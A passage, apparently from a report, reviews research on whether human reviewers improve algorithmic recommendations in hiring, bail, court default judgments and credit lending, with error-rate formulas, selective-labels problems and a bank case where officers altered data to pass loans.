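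Another problem, raised by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that the instructions for the two tools differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that one tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so nobody can tell whether they reacted to the numbers or the wording. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

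### Rejecting good advice

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. These recruiters had read that their tool was right in more than 99% of cases and had tried it out with feedback, yet they overrode about 15% of its recommendations. Nearly all of the tool's recommendations were correct, so the false override rate was also about 15%. Psychologists call this reluctance to accept a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*.

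Overriding the 85% tool also made recruiters less accurate overall. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always agreed with it. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. His argument is strong for Dell'Acqua's task, in which recruiters only had to guess a test score and had no information beyond the application. It is weaker for the car loan, where the officer can find a payslip that the model never used.

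Dell'Acqua does not report detection rates, but one can estimate them roughly from the table, because overriding a wrong answer in a yes-or-no task always gives the right one. The recruiters with the 85% tool seem to have corrected about half of its errors and wrongly changed about a fifth of its correct answers. The same calculation for the 75% tool gives a detection rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe of people who misjudged 28% of applicants on their own. The published follow rates may therefore not be a simple count of agreement.

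Similarly, the European professionals earned no more with the tools than without them, because they overrode so much advice that would have paid off. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias. They add that participants overrode the fair tool partly to favour the kinds of applicants they already preferred. A manager who saw these overrides in a log might mistake them for careful review.

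### Advice that a reviewer can check

Reviewers did better in a legal experiment that let them click to see the evidence for each recommendation. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt claims at the Superior Court of Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the defendant does not respond, and defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. Someone at the court therefore has to check the claim without hearing the other side. For example, the claim must be recent enough, and the documents must show who owns the debt.

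The researchers built an assistant on a large language model, the type of system behind AI chatbots. For each requirement, it proposes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the court file that support its answer. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 real cases, spending at most ten minutes on each. The students used the assistant for half of the reviews.

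On average across the requirements, students with the assistant judged correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it, and they worked about a quarter faster. Each group had 11 reviews of claims with the most serious defects, which should have prevented any judgment. Students with the assistant rejected the claim in 9 of these reviews, and students without it in 8. Students with the assistant also caught 17 of 18 claims that asked for too much money, while those without it caught 11.

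The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how often an aided student accepted a wrong recommendation in a case that an unaided student got right. This happened for several requirements, but in few cases for each. Aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also made fewer unnecessary rejections than unaided students, who made them often. For most requirements, students and assistant together were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

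The researchers suggest that assistants will help most where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it. In the court files, the date of the last payment is on a particular page, so a student can check the assistant's answer by clicking on the quotation. A loan officer can check the income behind a credit score in the same way. But nothing in the file can confirm a 12% chance of default, because the applicant has not yet repaid or defaulted.

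### How a review step becomes a rubber stamp

Reviewers can come to confirm every recommendation without deciding to. Five ordinary features of the job make this more likely, and the experiments above deliberately varied only one of them, the tool's error rate.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. A loan officer who has already read the recommendation "decline" may take three months of low income as confirmation, while a fresh reader might ask what happened in those months. Recommendations do influence people. In the European experiment, the tool's grades affected choices even after the researchers had accounted for the applicants' characteristics. But these studies compared people who saw a recommendation with people who did not, so the reviewers may have treated the recommendation as extra information, which can be quite reasonable, rather than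 anchoring on it. To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to show the recommendation to some reviewers at the start and to others only after they had recorded their own view.

The officer also learns from experience that the software is usually right. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how this can lead a sensible person to stop checking. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and checking a case takes effort worth *C* but always reveals the truth. After seeing the software's output, the reviewer believes the likelier answer has a probability *P* of being correct. Accepting that answer is worth *P* on average, and checking is worth 1 − *C*, so the reviewer checks only when *P* is less than 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, they will check a case where they are 80% sure but not one where they are 95% sure. As the software improves, more cases pass the 90% mark, and the reviewer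 misses all the errors among them. Skipping these checks saves the reviewer effort, but an applicant refused by mistake would probably want them to check.

The extra time that recruiters spent with the 75% tool fits this model. However, the model assumes that checking always works, even though recruiters without a tool were wrong 28% of the time. The experiment also didn't test rare errors. The less accurate tools failed often, in 15% or 25% of cases, and the near-perfect tool gave recruiters nothing to catch. None of these experiments shows how people behave, after months of agreeing with software, when it is wrong once in 50 cases.

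A heavy workload makes checking harder. In the Los Angeles court, where staff were not using AI, Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a case, with files averaging about 55 pages. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although the researchers found that 6 had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. In effect, the court was rubber-stamping creditors' requests, as a reviewer might rubber-stamp software recommendations. The students did far better even without the assistant, but they had ten minutes per case and a checklist, and they knew they were in a study. Nobody varied the time limit by itself, so it is unclear how much of the problem was due to workload.

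Overriding often means more work and a greater risk of blame for the reviewer than confirming does. If the bank requires a written justification only for overrides, an officer with 90 seconds per file who spends ten minutes on one has used up the time for almost seven other applicants. If the officer approves the loan and the woman stops paying, the bank can see who overruled the model, whereas it will probably never find out about a wrongly confirmed refusal. None of the experiments reproduced this imbalance. Dell'Acqua's bonus, for example, rewarded a correct agreement as much as a correct override. If the imbalance matters as much as it seems it should, reviewers in a real bank would override less than the participants did.

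Finally, people may have less reason to check when they share responsibility for the outcome. The officer may assume that the developers tested the model and that a wronged applicant will complain, while the developers may assume that the officer will catch whatever they missed. This is plausible, but these experiments do not test it. Dell'Acqua asked his recruiters whether they felt personally responsible for their decisions, but his results do not include their answers.

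### From experiments to daily work

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble a real job. Wilson and colleagues' participants were members of the public who spent about 25 minutes on the study. Gaudeul and colleagues used professionals, but the "applicants" were people doing sums, and some participants objected to the choice of characteristics on the screen. Dell'Acqua's experiment came closest to normal work, because his job advertisement told recruiters that they were screening candidates for a large organisation, but they worked for only an hour. A shop manager who has approved the same software's rota every Thursday for two years may be much less alert than any of these people, but may also know the staff well enough to spot errors that no participant could have found.

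In a study of real recruitment, reviewers corrected some of a tool's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter saw a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they could use or skip. They could then search the CV database themselves before contacting around 20 people.

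The researchers used a ratio to compare women's chance of selection with men's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be selected.

| Group of candidates | Ratio of women's to men's chances |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, where recruiters used the list | 0.71 |
| Candidates contacted from that list | 0.79 |
| Candidates found by the recruiter's own search after using the list | 0.88 |
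| Candidates contacted where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more gender-balanced group than the candidates at the top of it, and their own searches afterwards were even more balanced. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps subconsciously. But the site hid names, photos and gender, so recruiters could only have guessed who was a woman from the rest of the CV. The researchers worked out many candidates' gender from their first names.

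Kaya and Bogers also think that seeing the recommendations first made the later searches fairer. That is hard to establish, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's industry or how difficult it seemed. They skipped the list for 21,695 vacancies (37%), which may have differed from the others from the start. The ratios also compare all women and men with CVs online, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so part of the gap may reflect which jobs employers were advertising.

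One of the two researchers works for Jobindex. The company does not know who was eventually hired, so the data cannot show whether recruiters improved on the recommendations in any respect other than gender balance. The Danish recruiters' task also differed from confirming a decision. They had to produce a list of people to contact and could ignore the software and build one from scratch, whereas a loan officer whose screen already reads "decline" can finish the case by agreeing.

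## When does a review step reduce errors?

A reviewer who corrects some wrong recommendations will usually also change some correct ones. The review step reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

Suppose the software errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer has a detection rate *d* and a false override rate *f*. After review, two groups of errors remain: the wrong recommendations that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), and the correct ones that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate is now

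*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review it would be *e*, so review helps only if

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

A review step reduces errors only if the reviewer changes wrong recommendations at a sufficiently higher rate than correct ones. The ratio of those two rates must exceed the number of correct recommendations the software makes for every wrong one. If the software gets nine right for each one it gets wrong, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

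If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong ones but also overrides 5% of the correct ones fixes 30 errors and creates 45, raising the total from 100 to 115. A second reviewer who catches the same share but overrides only 2% of the correct ones creates 18 errors, lowering the total to 88. A bank that counted only the errors caught would rate the two reviewers equally.

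| Software's error rate | *d*/*f* must exceed | Highest false override rate at which a 30% detection rate still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.6% |

Review reduces errors only if reviewers override wrong recommendations often enough relative to correct ones, and the ratio they need rises as the software becomes more accurate. With a tool that is right 85% of the time, reviewers must be more than about 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. By a rough estimate, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% tool were 2.5 times as likely to do so.

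### When one error costs more than the other

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but some cost a lender more than others. In the car loan example, a wrongful refusal costs the bank €1,000 and a wrongful approval costs €9,000.

Suppose the reviewer with the 2% false override rate is lenient and only turns refusals into approvals. The 30 corrections earn the bank €30,000, but the 18 new errors are loans to borrowers who default, which cost it €162,000. Errors fall from 100 to 88, yet the bank is €132,000 worse off. Suppose instead that the reviewer with the 5% rate is strict and only turns approvals into refusals. Errors rise from 100 to 115, but the bank saves €270,000 by avoiding 30 defaults and loses only €45,000 by refusing 45 people who would have repaid, so it is €225,000 better off.

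These are only the bank's costs. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant more than €4,400, for example because she cannot get to work without a car, the lenient reviewer does more good than harm overall, leaving aside the effect of a default on the borrower. The organisation has to decide whose losses to count before it can say whether its review step works.

It also has to decide what "wrong" means. In the calculations above, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. By that standard, most refusals just above the cut-off are wrong. Of 100 applicants with a 12% chance of default, about 88 would repay, but the bank would still lose €20,000 by lending to all of them. The alternative is to call a recommendation wrong if it conflicts with the evidence, as the score conflicted with the payslips marked "parental leave". A loan officer can find such a conflict without waiting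 to see who repays.

### What separates good overrides from guesses

A reviewer who overrides at random changes wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, so *d*/*f* is 1. That reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than half the time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found overrides this poor in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm. In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The working-paper version adds that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

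The most obvious way to catch more errors without more false overrides is to give the reviewer facts that the AI lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models decisions in which the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. People tend to treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, so they count the shared evidence twice. A loan officer who sees "decline" and then three months of low income may count these as two separate reasons to refuse the applicant, when the low income is what produced the recommendation. In the paper's model, if the overlap is large enough, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person assisted by the AI, however good the AI becomes. This result is theoretical and assumes that people do not learn to correct for the overlap, but it is a good reason to doubt a review step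 in which the officer only rereads the AI's data.

A review step is also more likely to reduce errors if the reviewer's errors differ from the model's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows in a stylised model that if two parties' errors are too closely correlated, no way of combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Its example is two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share rules of thumb. A recruiter reviewing a screening tool trained on their own past choices is in a similar position.

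Review can add errors even when the reviewer and the software make different mistakes. For example, a loan officer might be right 80% of the time, make errors unrelated to the software's, and always follow her own opinion. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, she corrects 80 of them but changes 180 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 200 errors. To do better, she has to know when to trust her own judgment. If she overrides the software only when she is sure, and this gives her 50 of the 80 corrections and 10 of the 180 mistakes, 60 errors remain.

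*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that if a fixed rule for combining the parties' stated probabilities never does worse than the least accurate party, it must essentially always follow the same party, except when another is completely certain. This suggests a simple policy of following one party unless another is sure. In lending, this might mean following the score even when the officer has a bad feeling about the applicant, unless the officer also has a document that settles the point. A payslip can come close to doing that.

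### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In standardised differences, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers do, this shortfall was 0.27.

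The averages matter less here than who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's (−0.54). Two tasks from the same experimenters illustrate this, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
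| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI had the same error rate in both tasks, so to reduce errors in either one, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. They did this in the bird task but not in the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

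Those experiments are now old, and the overall loss they found was not stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss. But the loss reappears in newer research. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better separately, the people or the AI (−0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual entries may be wrong. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so its figures are more relevant to a chatbot that assesses CVs than to a credit score.

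*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception to the average. People who made inventory decisions with both a language model and a conventional planning algorithm scored about 10% higher than the better of two pairings, the algorithm with a person and the algorithm with the language model.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge in a bail case saw a risk tool's recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement with the tool from about 70% to 75% but did not improve the decisions. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Angelova and colleagues that most judges would have done better not to override the algorithm.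 The two studies used different methods and data, and a bank cannot infer from either whether its own reviewers would reduce errors.

### Reviewing fewer cases

In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the task had better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain this. The simplest way to divide the work at a review step is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help.

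A reviewer who adds errors when reviewing every case can reduce them when the software refers only the cases more likely to be wrong. The reviewer with a 30% detection rate and a 5% false override rate raised errors from 100 to 115 by reviewing all 1,000 cases. Suppose the software instead refers 200 cases, 60 of them wrong. Because 30% of these cases are wrong, the detection rate needs to be only 2.3 times the false override rate to reduce errors, down from 9 times. The reviewer corrects 18 errors and creates 7, leaving 89 in total. The reviewer never sees the other 40 errors, which are like that of the man whose mixed-up credit file put him at 20%.

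Referral works only if the software reports lower confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The person and the AI together outperformed both the person and the AI alone more often when this separation was better. If a model reports the same confidence in every answer, a bank can't use that confidence to choose which 200 files to refer.

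Referral also saves time, which is short in most review steps. If a lender handles 600 cases a day and each review takes six minutes, it needs 60 hours of review a day, or nearly nine people working seven hours each. With three people, it can give every case about two minutes or give 210 cases the full six. Even with all 60 hours, the benefit may be small. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer with a 30% detection rate and a 2% false override rate corrects 18 errors a day and creates about 11, so each net error removed takes more than eight hours of review.

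Assigning cases to reviewers is a further problem. If one fraud analyst is better than all the others, a system that assigns cases by accuracy alone will send that analyst everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that the best analyst should get the hardest cases, so the system must take capacity into account. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) presents such a system. It estimates how likely each analyst is to err on a case, then assigns cases to minimise the cost of errors within everyone's workload. It cut that cost by 8.4% on average, but the nine analysts were simulated, so the result does not account for reviewers getting tired or starting to agree with everything.

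A lender could also limit errors in the cases that nobody reviews. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using experts' evaluations to decide which AI answers to release and which to pass to a person, so that the error rate among the released answers stays under a chosen limit. The experts must be able to tell whether an answer was right. They can judge whether a payslip supports the stated income, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

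### The borrower who never got the loan

A bank can find out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it approves the loan. Similarly, an employer doesn't see how the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

A bank can see when approved borrowers default, but it cannot see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it doesn't learn when a reviewer has wrongly confirmed a refusal. If it judged reviewers by defaults alone, it would favour those who refuse the most people.

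The bank may also misjudge its software. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which a test on previously accepted borrowers predicted a default rate of about 1% among the applicants the model approved, when the true rate was about 21%. Overrides can make the problem worse. If officers refuse people for reasons they do not record, such as a court judgment over a debt, accepted and refused applicants with identical data may differ in ways that no later analysis can detect.

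The most direct way to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some applicants at random. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications this way. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those the company had accepted normally. The company's acceptance rate had ranged from 20% to 40%. If the rate was 30% and the groups are otherwise comparable, about 78% of refused applicants would have defaulted. The company could not have made this estimate from records of its ordinary decisions. The experiment was expensive because two-thirds of the random loans went bad. A lender could reduce the cost by randomising only near the cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about applicants far below it.

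A cheaper way to test a review step is to compare two randomly chosen groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this comparison can show the difference in error rates between two ways of deciding, even though each error rate stays unknown. Suppose a bank randomly splits 2,000 applicants into two equal groups. Officers review the software's recommendations for one group before they take effect, while the recommendations for the other group take effect immediately.

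| | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 540 | 60 |
| With review | 570 | 50 |

Let *N* be the unknown number of people in each group who would repay a loan if they got one. The software alone makes 60 wrongful approvals and *N* − 540 wrongful refusals, for a total of *N* − 480 errors. With review, there are 50 wrongful approvals and *N* − 570 wrongful refusals, for a total of *N* − 520. Review removes 40 errors, whatever *N* is. This comparison is valid only if the groups are large enough for *N* to be nearly the same in both, and if applicants don't behave differently because an officer looked at their file. In Europe, the group assessed by software alone would be receiving solely automated decisions, which carry legal duties.

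Other methods use the differences that already exist between officers. If files are assigned at random, and one officer approves 80% of applicants while another approves 60%, the first officer's loans include some to people the second would have refused, and these provide evidence of how such people repay. But this gives no information about applicants whom every officer refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections assume everybody has some chance of being selected, and that this assumption is rarely reasonable.

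Lenders can also use refused applicants' data to guess whether those applicants would have defaulted, a practice called *reject inference*. On the Monedo data, the crudest guess, that every refused applicant would have defaulted, produced a worse model than ignoring refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues' method reduced the default rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%, and they call the potential of such methods modest.

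All such guesses are least reliable when officers see things that the data does not record, which is also when a good reviewer is most useful. In that case, the people they approved differ from the people they refused in unknown ways, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this leads to misleading evaluations. Without further assumptions, the analyst may be able to give only a range for the error rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives results of this kind. Seeded cases avoid the problem because whoever plants the error knows the right answer, but they measure only whether reviewers find the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

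## What can a reviewer add to a credit score?

A loan officer can improve on a credit score by finding a mistake in its data or by learning a fact that the data leaves out. Studies of real lenders suggest that officers know such facts about some borrowers. But records from one bank, where officers earned bigger bonuses for lending more, show officers changing the data until applications passed.

### From application to decision

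A lender first confirms that the credit file belongs to the applicant and compares the income on the form with the account history. A model then turns this data into a score.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, describe how a major European bank did this. It added up partial scores for the applicant's credit bureau record, personal characteristics such as age, savings account, existing loans and finances. If *s* is the total and *a* is a constant, the estimated probability of default is

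1/(1 + exp(*a* + *s*))

where exp is the exponential function, so a higher total means a safer borrower.

The lender compares the result with its cut-off, 10% in the car loan example, and checks policy rules that apply regardless of the score. For instance, it might refuse anyone whose rent, childcare and loan payments would exceed 45% of their net income. An officer then sees only the cases in the referral band, 6% to 15% in the example.

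*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the German research institute HIIG, found that banks often use a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who decides. Front-desk staff can see the score but cannot change a green or red result, so the person who hears about an applicant's parental leave may not be able to act on it. One adviser told the researchers that he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on leave, but a caseworker told him to process the application manually.

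Most of these systems used fixed if-then rules rather than AI that learns. Some staff did not know which kind they were using. HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

An officer who overrides a recommendation needs evidence that the applicant is safer or riskier than the score implies. If the officer approves people who fail the cut-off without such evidence, the bank loses an average of €200 per loan on applicants with a 12% risk of default, using the earlier figures. Refusing someone who passes requires a fact that makes them riskier, such as a job that ended last week. Without one, refusing applicants with an 8% risk costs the bank €200 each in lost profit. Of every 100 such applicants, 92 would have repaid, but the bank will never find out which ones.

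### When discretion helped

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders do better when they can adjust an AI model's recommendation. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All subscribed to a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider that moved the limit up or down, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

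Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. The lenders with the slider made a few large increases and many small cuts, and did not lend more in total.

Almost all of the improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little public information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed firms, or for private firms that used social media. Where many lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. Their sales orders grew faster overall, so they may have accepted some risk to win business.

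These results are encouraging, but a "default" here could be a bill that was a few days late, and two months is a short time. Many lenders had also already been departing from the recommended limits, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than comparing people with a model alone. Suppliers see their customers' orders and often talk to them, while a loan officer may know nothing about an applicant beyond the file.

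Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, studied people who already knew a lot about borrowers before they received a score. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, made small loans to businesses without audited accounts. Its loan officers gathered the facts themselves, for example by counting occupied tables in a restaurant at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then discussed each application.

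For four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures. The committee either never saw the score, saw it at the start, or saw it after making a provisional decision. Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision in 11% of cases, and either passed them to a regional manager or sent the officer for more information. Scores reduced this share by 4.6 percentage points. Committees with scores also spent more time on each application, about 5.5 minutes instead of 4.7.

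When committees had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, three-quarters of the improvement came before they saw it. The score contained only information already in the file, so the prospect of seeing it seems to have made members use the file better. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why, but one possibility they raise is that members worried about their reputation as good evaluators.

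This comparison is close to the test of anchoring that the hiring experiments lacked, and when committees saw the score made no clear difference to loan sizes or defaults. However, by the third month committees seem to have learned to predict the score from the file. They also rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, because officers had already filtered out weak applicants. The result may therefore not apply to an officer whose screen shows "decline".

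Evidence from car loans is less favourable to human judgment. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This is a problem for referral bands, which send people the difficult cases. But the experiment did not test people who review an algorithm's recommendation and can check a payslip.

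*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, where officers decided alone until 2020 and AI decided alone from 2021. Since mid-2023, officers have decided with AI recommendations. The paper reports that these officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to enter in a database or hard for others to verify. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

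Encouraging reviewers to disagree with the AI may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions after they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

### Changing the data instead of the decision

The European bank that Berg and colleagues studied did not let officers override its rating. But if an application failed, the officer could change the data and ask for a new rating.

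In one case, a customer with debts of €23,000 wanted to borrow €4,000, but the rating was one step too low to pass. The officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, which made it fail again, put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

The researchers looked for this behaviour in 242,011 applications from 2008 to 2010. Ratings ran from 1 (best) to 24, and in January 2009 the bank changed the worst acceptable rating from 14 to 11. An application first rated 12 would have passed before the change but now failed. Officers made an average of 0.83 more scoring attempts on each such application than they had before the change.

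The default rates suggest that these attempts were not honest corrections. Among loans that only just passed the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Defaults were also more common when officers had reduced the recorded debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out, whereas adding income would have required a document.

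Small changes were enough for an application to pass. Among applications that failed at first, the score for the customer's finances rose by an average of 0.188 between the first and last attempt. In the formula above, a rise of that size would lower a 12% chance of default to about 10.2%, just above the cut-off in the car loan example.

Officers had a strong reason to do this, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary that depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a lender that moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume.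 Officers approved more and larger loans, and default rates rose by 28%.

Loan officers therefore still have discretion when a bank bans overrides, because they can change the data behind the score. Banning those changes too would leave real mistakes in place. A bank can let officers correct data if each correction is supported by a document and checked by someone who earns nothing from the loan. At the bank Berg and colleagues studied, the official systems kept only the last scoring attempt, so a correction looked the same as made-up data.

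### What to check in the file

A credit reviewer should look for problems that the score cannot reveal and that a document can settle.

| Problem | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or stale data | A loan repaid in May still counts as a debt in June | The earlier lender's closing statement |
| Mistaken identity | The credit file includes the debts of a man with the same name | Date of birth and past addresses, compared with an identity document |
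| Irregular income | A wedding photographer earns €18,000 from May to September and €6,000 in the other seven months | Tax returns or invoices for at least a full year |
| A recent change in circumstances | An applicant has returned from parental leave, or has just lost a job | The latest payslip and the employment contract |
| A thin credit file | A 22-year-old has never borrowed | Two years of rent and electricity payments |

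If a model uses the photographer's last three months of income, an application in March will show about €860 a month, although she averages €2,000 over the year. The officer should use the annual figure, but also check that she saves enough in summer to make the payments in February.

When a credit file mixes up two people, the applicant needs a new score, because the old one partly describes someone else. One man's mixed-up file gave him a score of 20%, outside the range that the lender refers to reviewers. To catch errors like this, a lender has to refer every application with a mismatched birth date or address, whatever its score.

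A reviewer can probably add the most when a credit file is thin. Costello and colleagues found the benefit of discretion among firms with little public information, and the slides for *Rise of the Machines* acknowledge that human underwriters can consider more nuanced information about applicants with thin files. But a lack of bad records does not show that someone is reliable, so the officer still needs positive evidence such as the rent payments.

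### What to leave out

Officers should not add their impressions of an applicant's character. An applicant who is nervous or speaks with a foreign accent may seem less trustworthy for reasons unrelated to repayment. HIIG notes that prejudice about people's life circumstances can impair an officer's assessment.

A practical test is whether a colleague who has never met the applicant could verify the fact. "Returned to full-time work on May 1" passes, and "seems responsible" does not. Some useful soft information would also fail. *Discussion*, a set of slides commenting on the Zhejiang study, lists family support and referrals among the subjects of officers' written comments. One supplier in Costello and colleagues' data had recorded a customer's promise that "we will eventually pay you guys". A supplier who has dealt with that customer for years may be right to believe the promise, but an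 officer who has known an applicant for ten minutes has much less reason to believe a similar one. In consumer lending, the risk of prejudice seems to justify excluding such information, even though some of it is useful.

Officers should also avoid double-counting information already in the score, which can include a loan officer's impressions. BancaMia's model, for example, included the officer's general sense of how organised a business was.

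### Unequal leniency and false reasons

Overrides can be unfair even when each one is well founded. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups narrowly fail because their income data is out of date. An officer asks 60 people in one group for a recent payslip but only 30 in the other. Half of the payslips in each group justify approval, so the officer approves 30 people in the first group and 15 in the second. A payslip supports every approval, so the lender can detect the unfairness only by comparing the groups. The lender can reduce this risk by asking everyone with the same data problem for the same document.

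An officer may also record a reason that differs from the real one. For example, an officer who refuses an applicant because of a bad feeling might select "insufficient income" from a menu. Recording a false reason can break the law in the United States. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to its official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

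US guidance on models is much less specific about overrides. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, sets no expectations for them. The 2011 guidance it replaced told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the same change in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

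Some of the new principles could still apply to overrides. For instance, they recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and they mention documentation that helps banks track exceptions. But the guidance is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so it would not cover most of the systems HIIG describes, even if an American bank used them.

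### A refused car loan, reviewed

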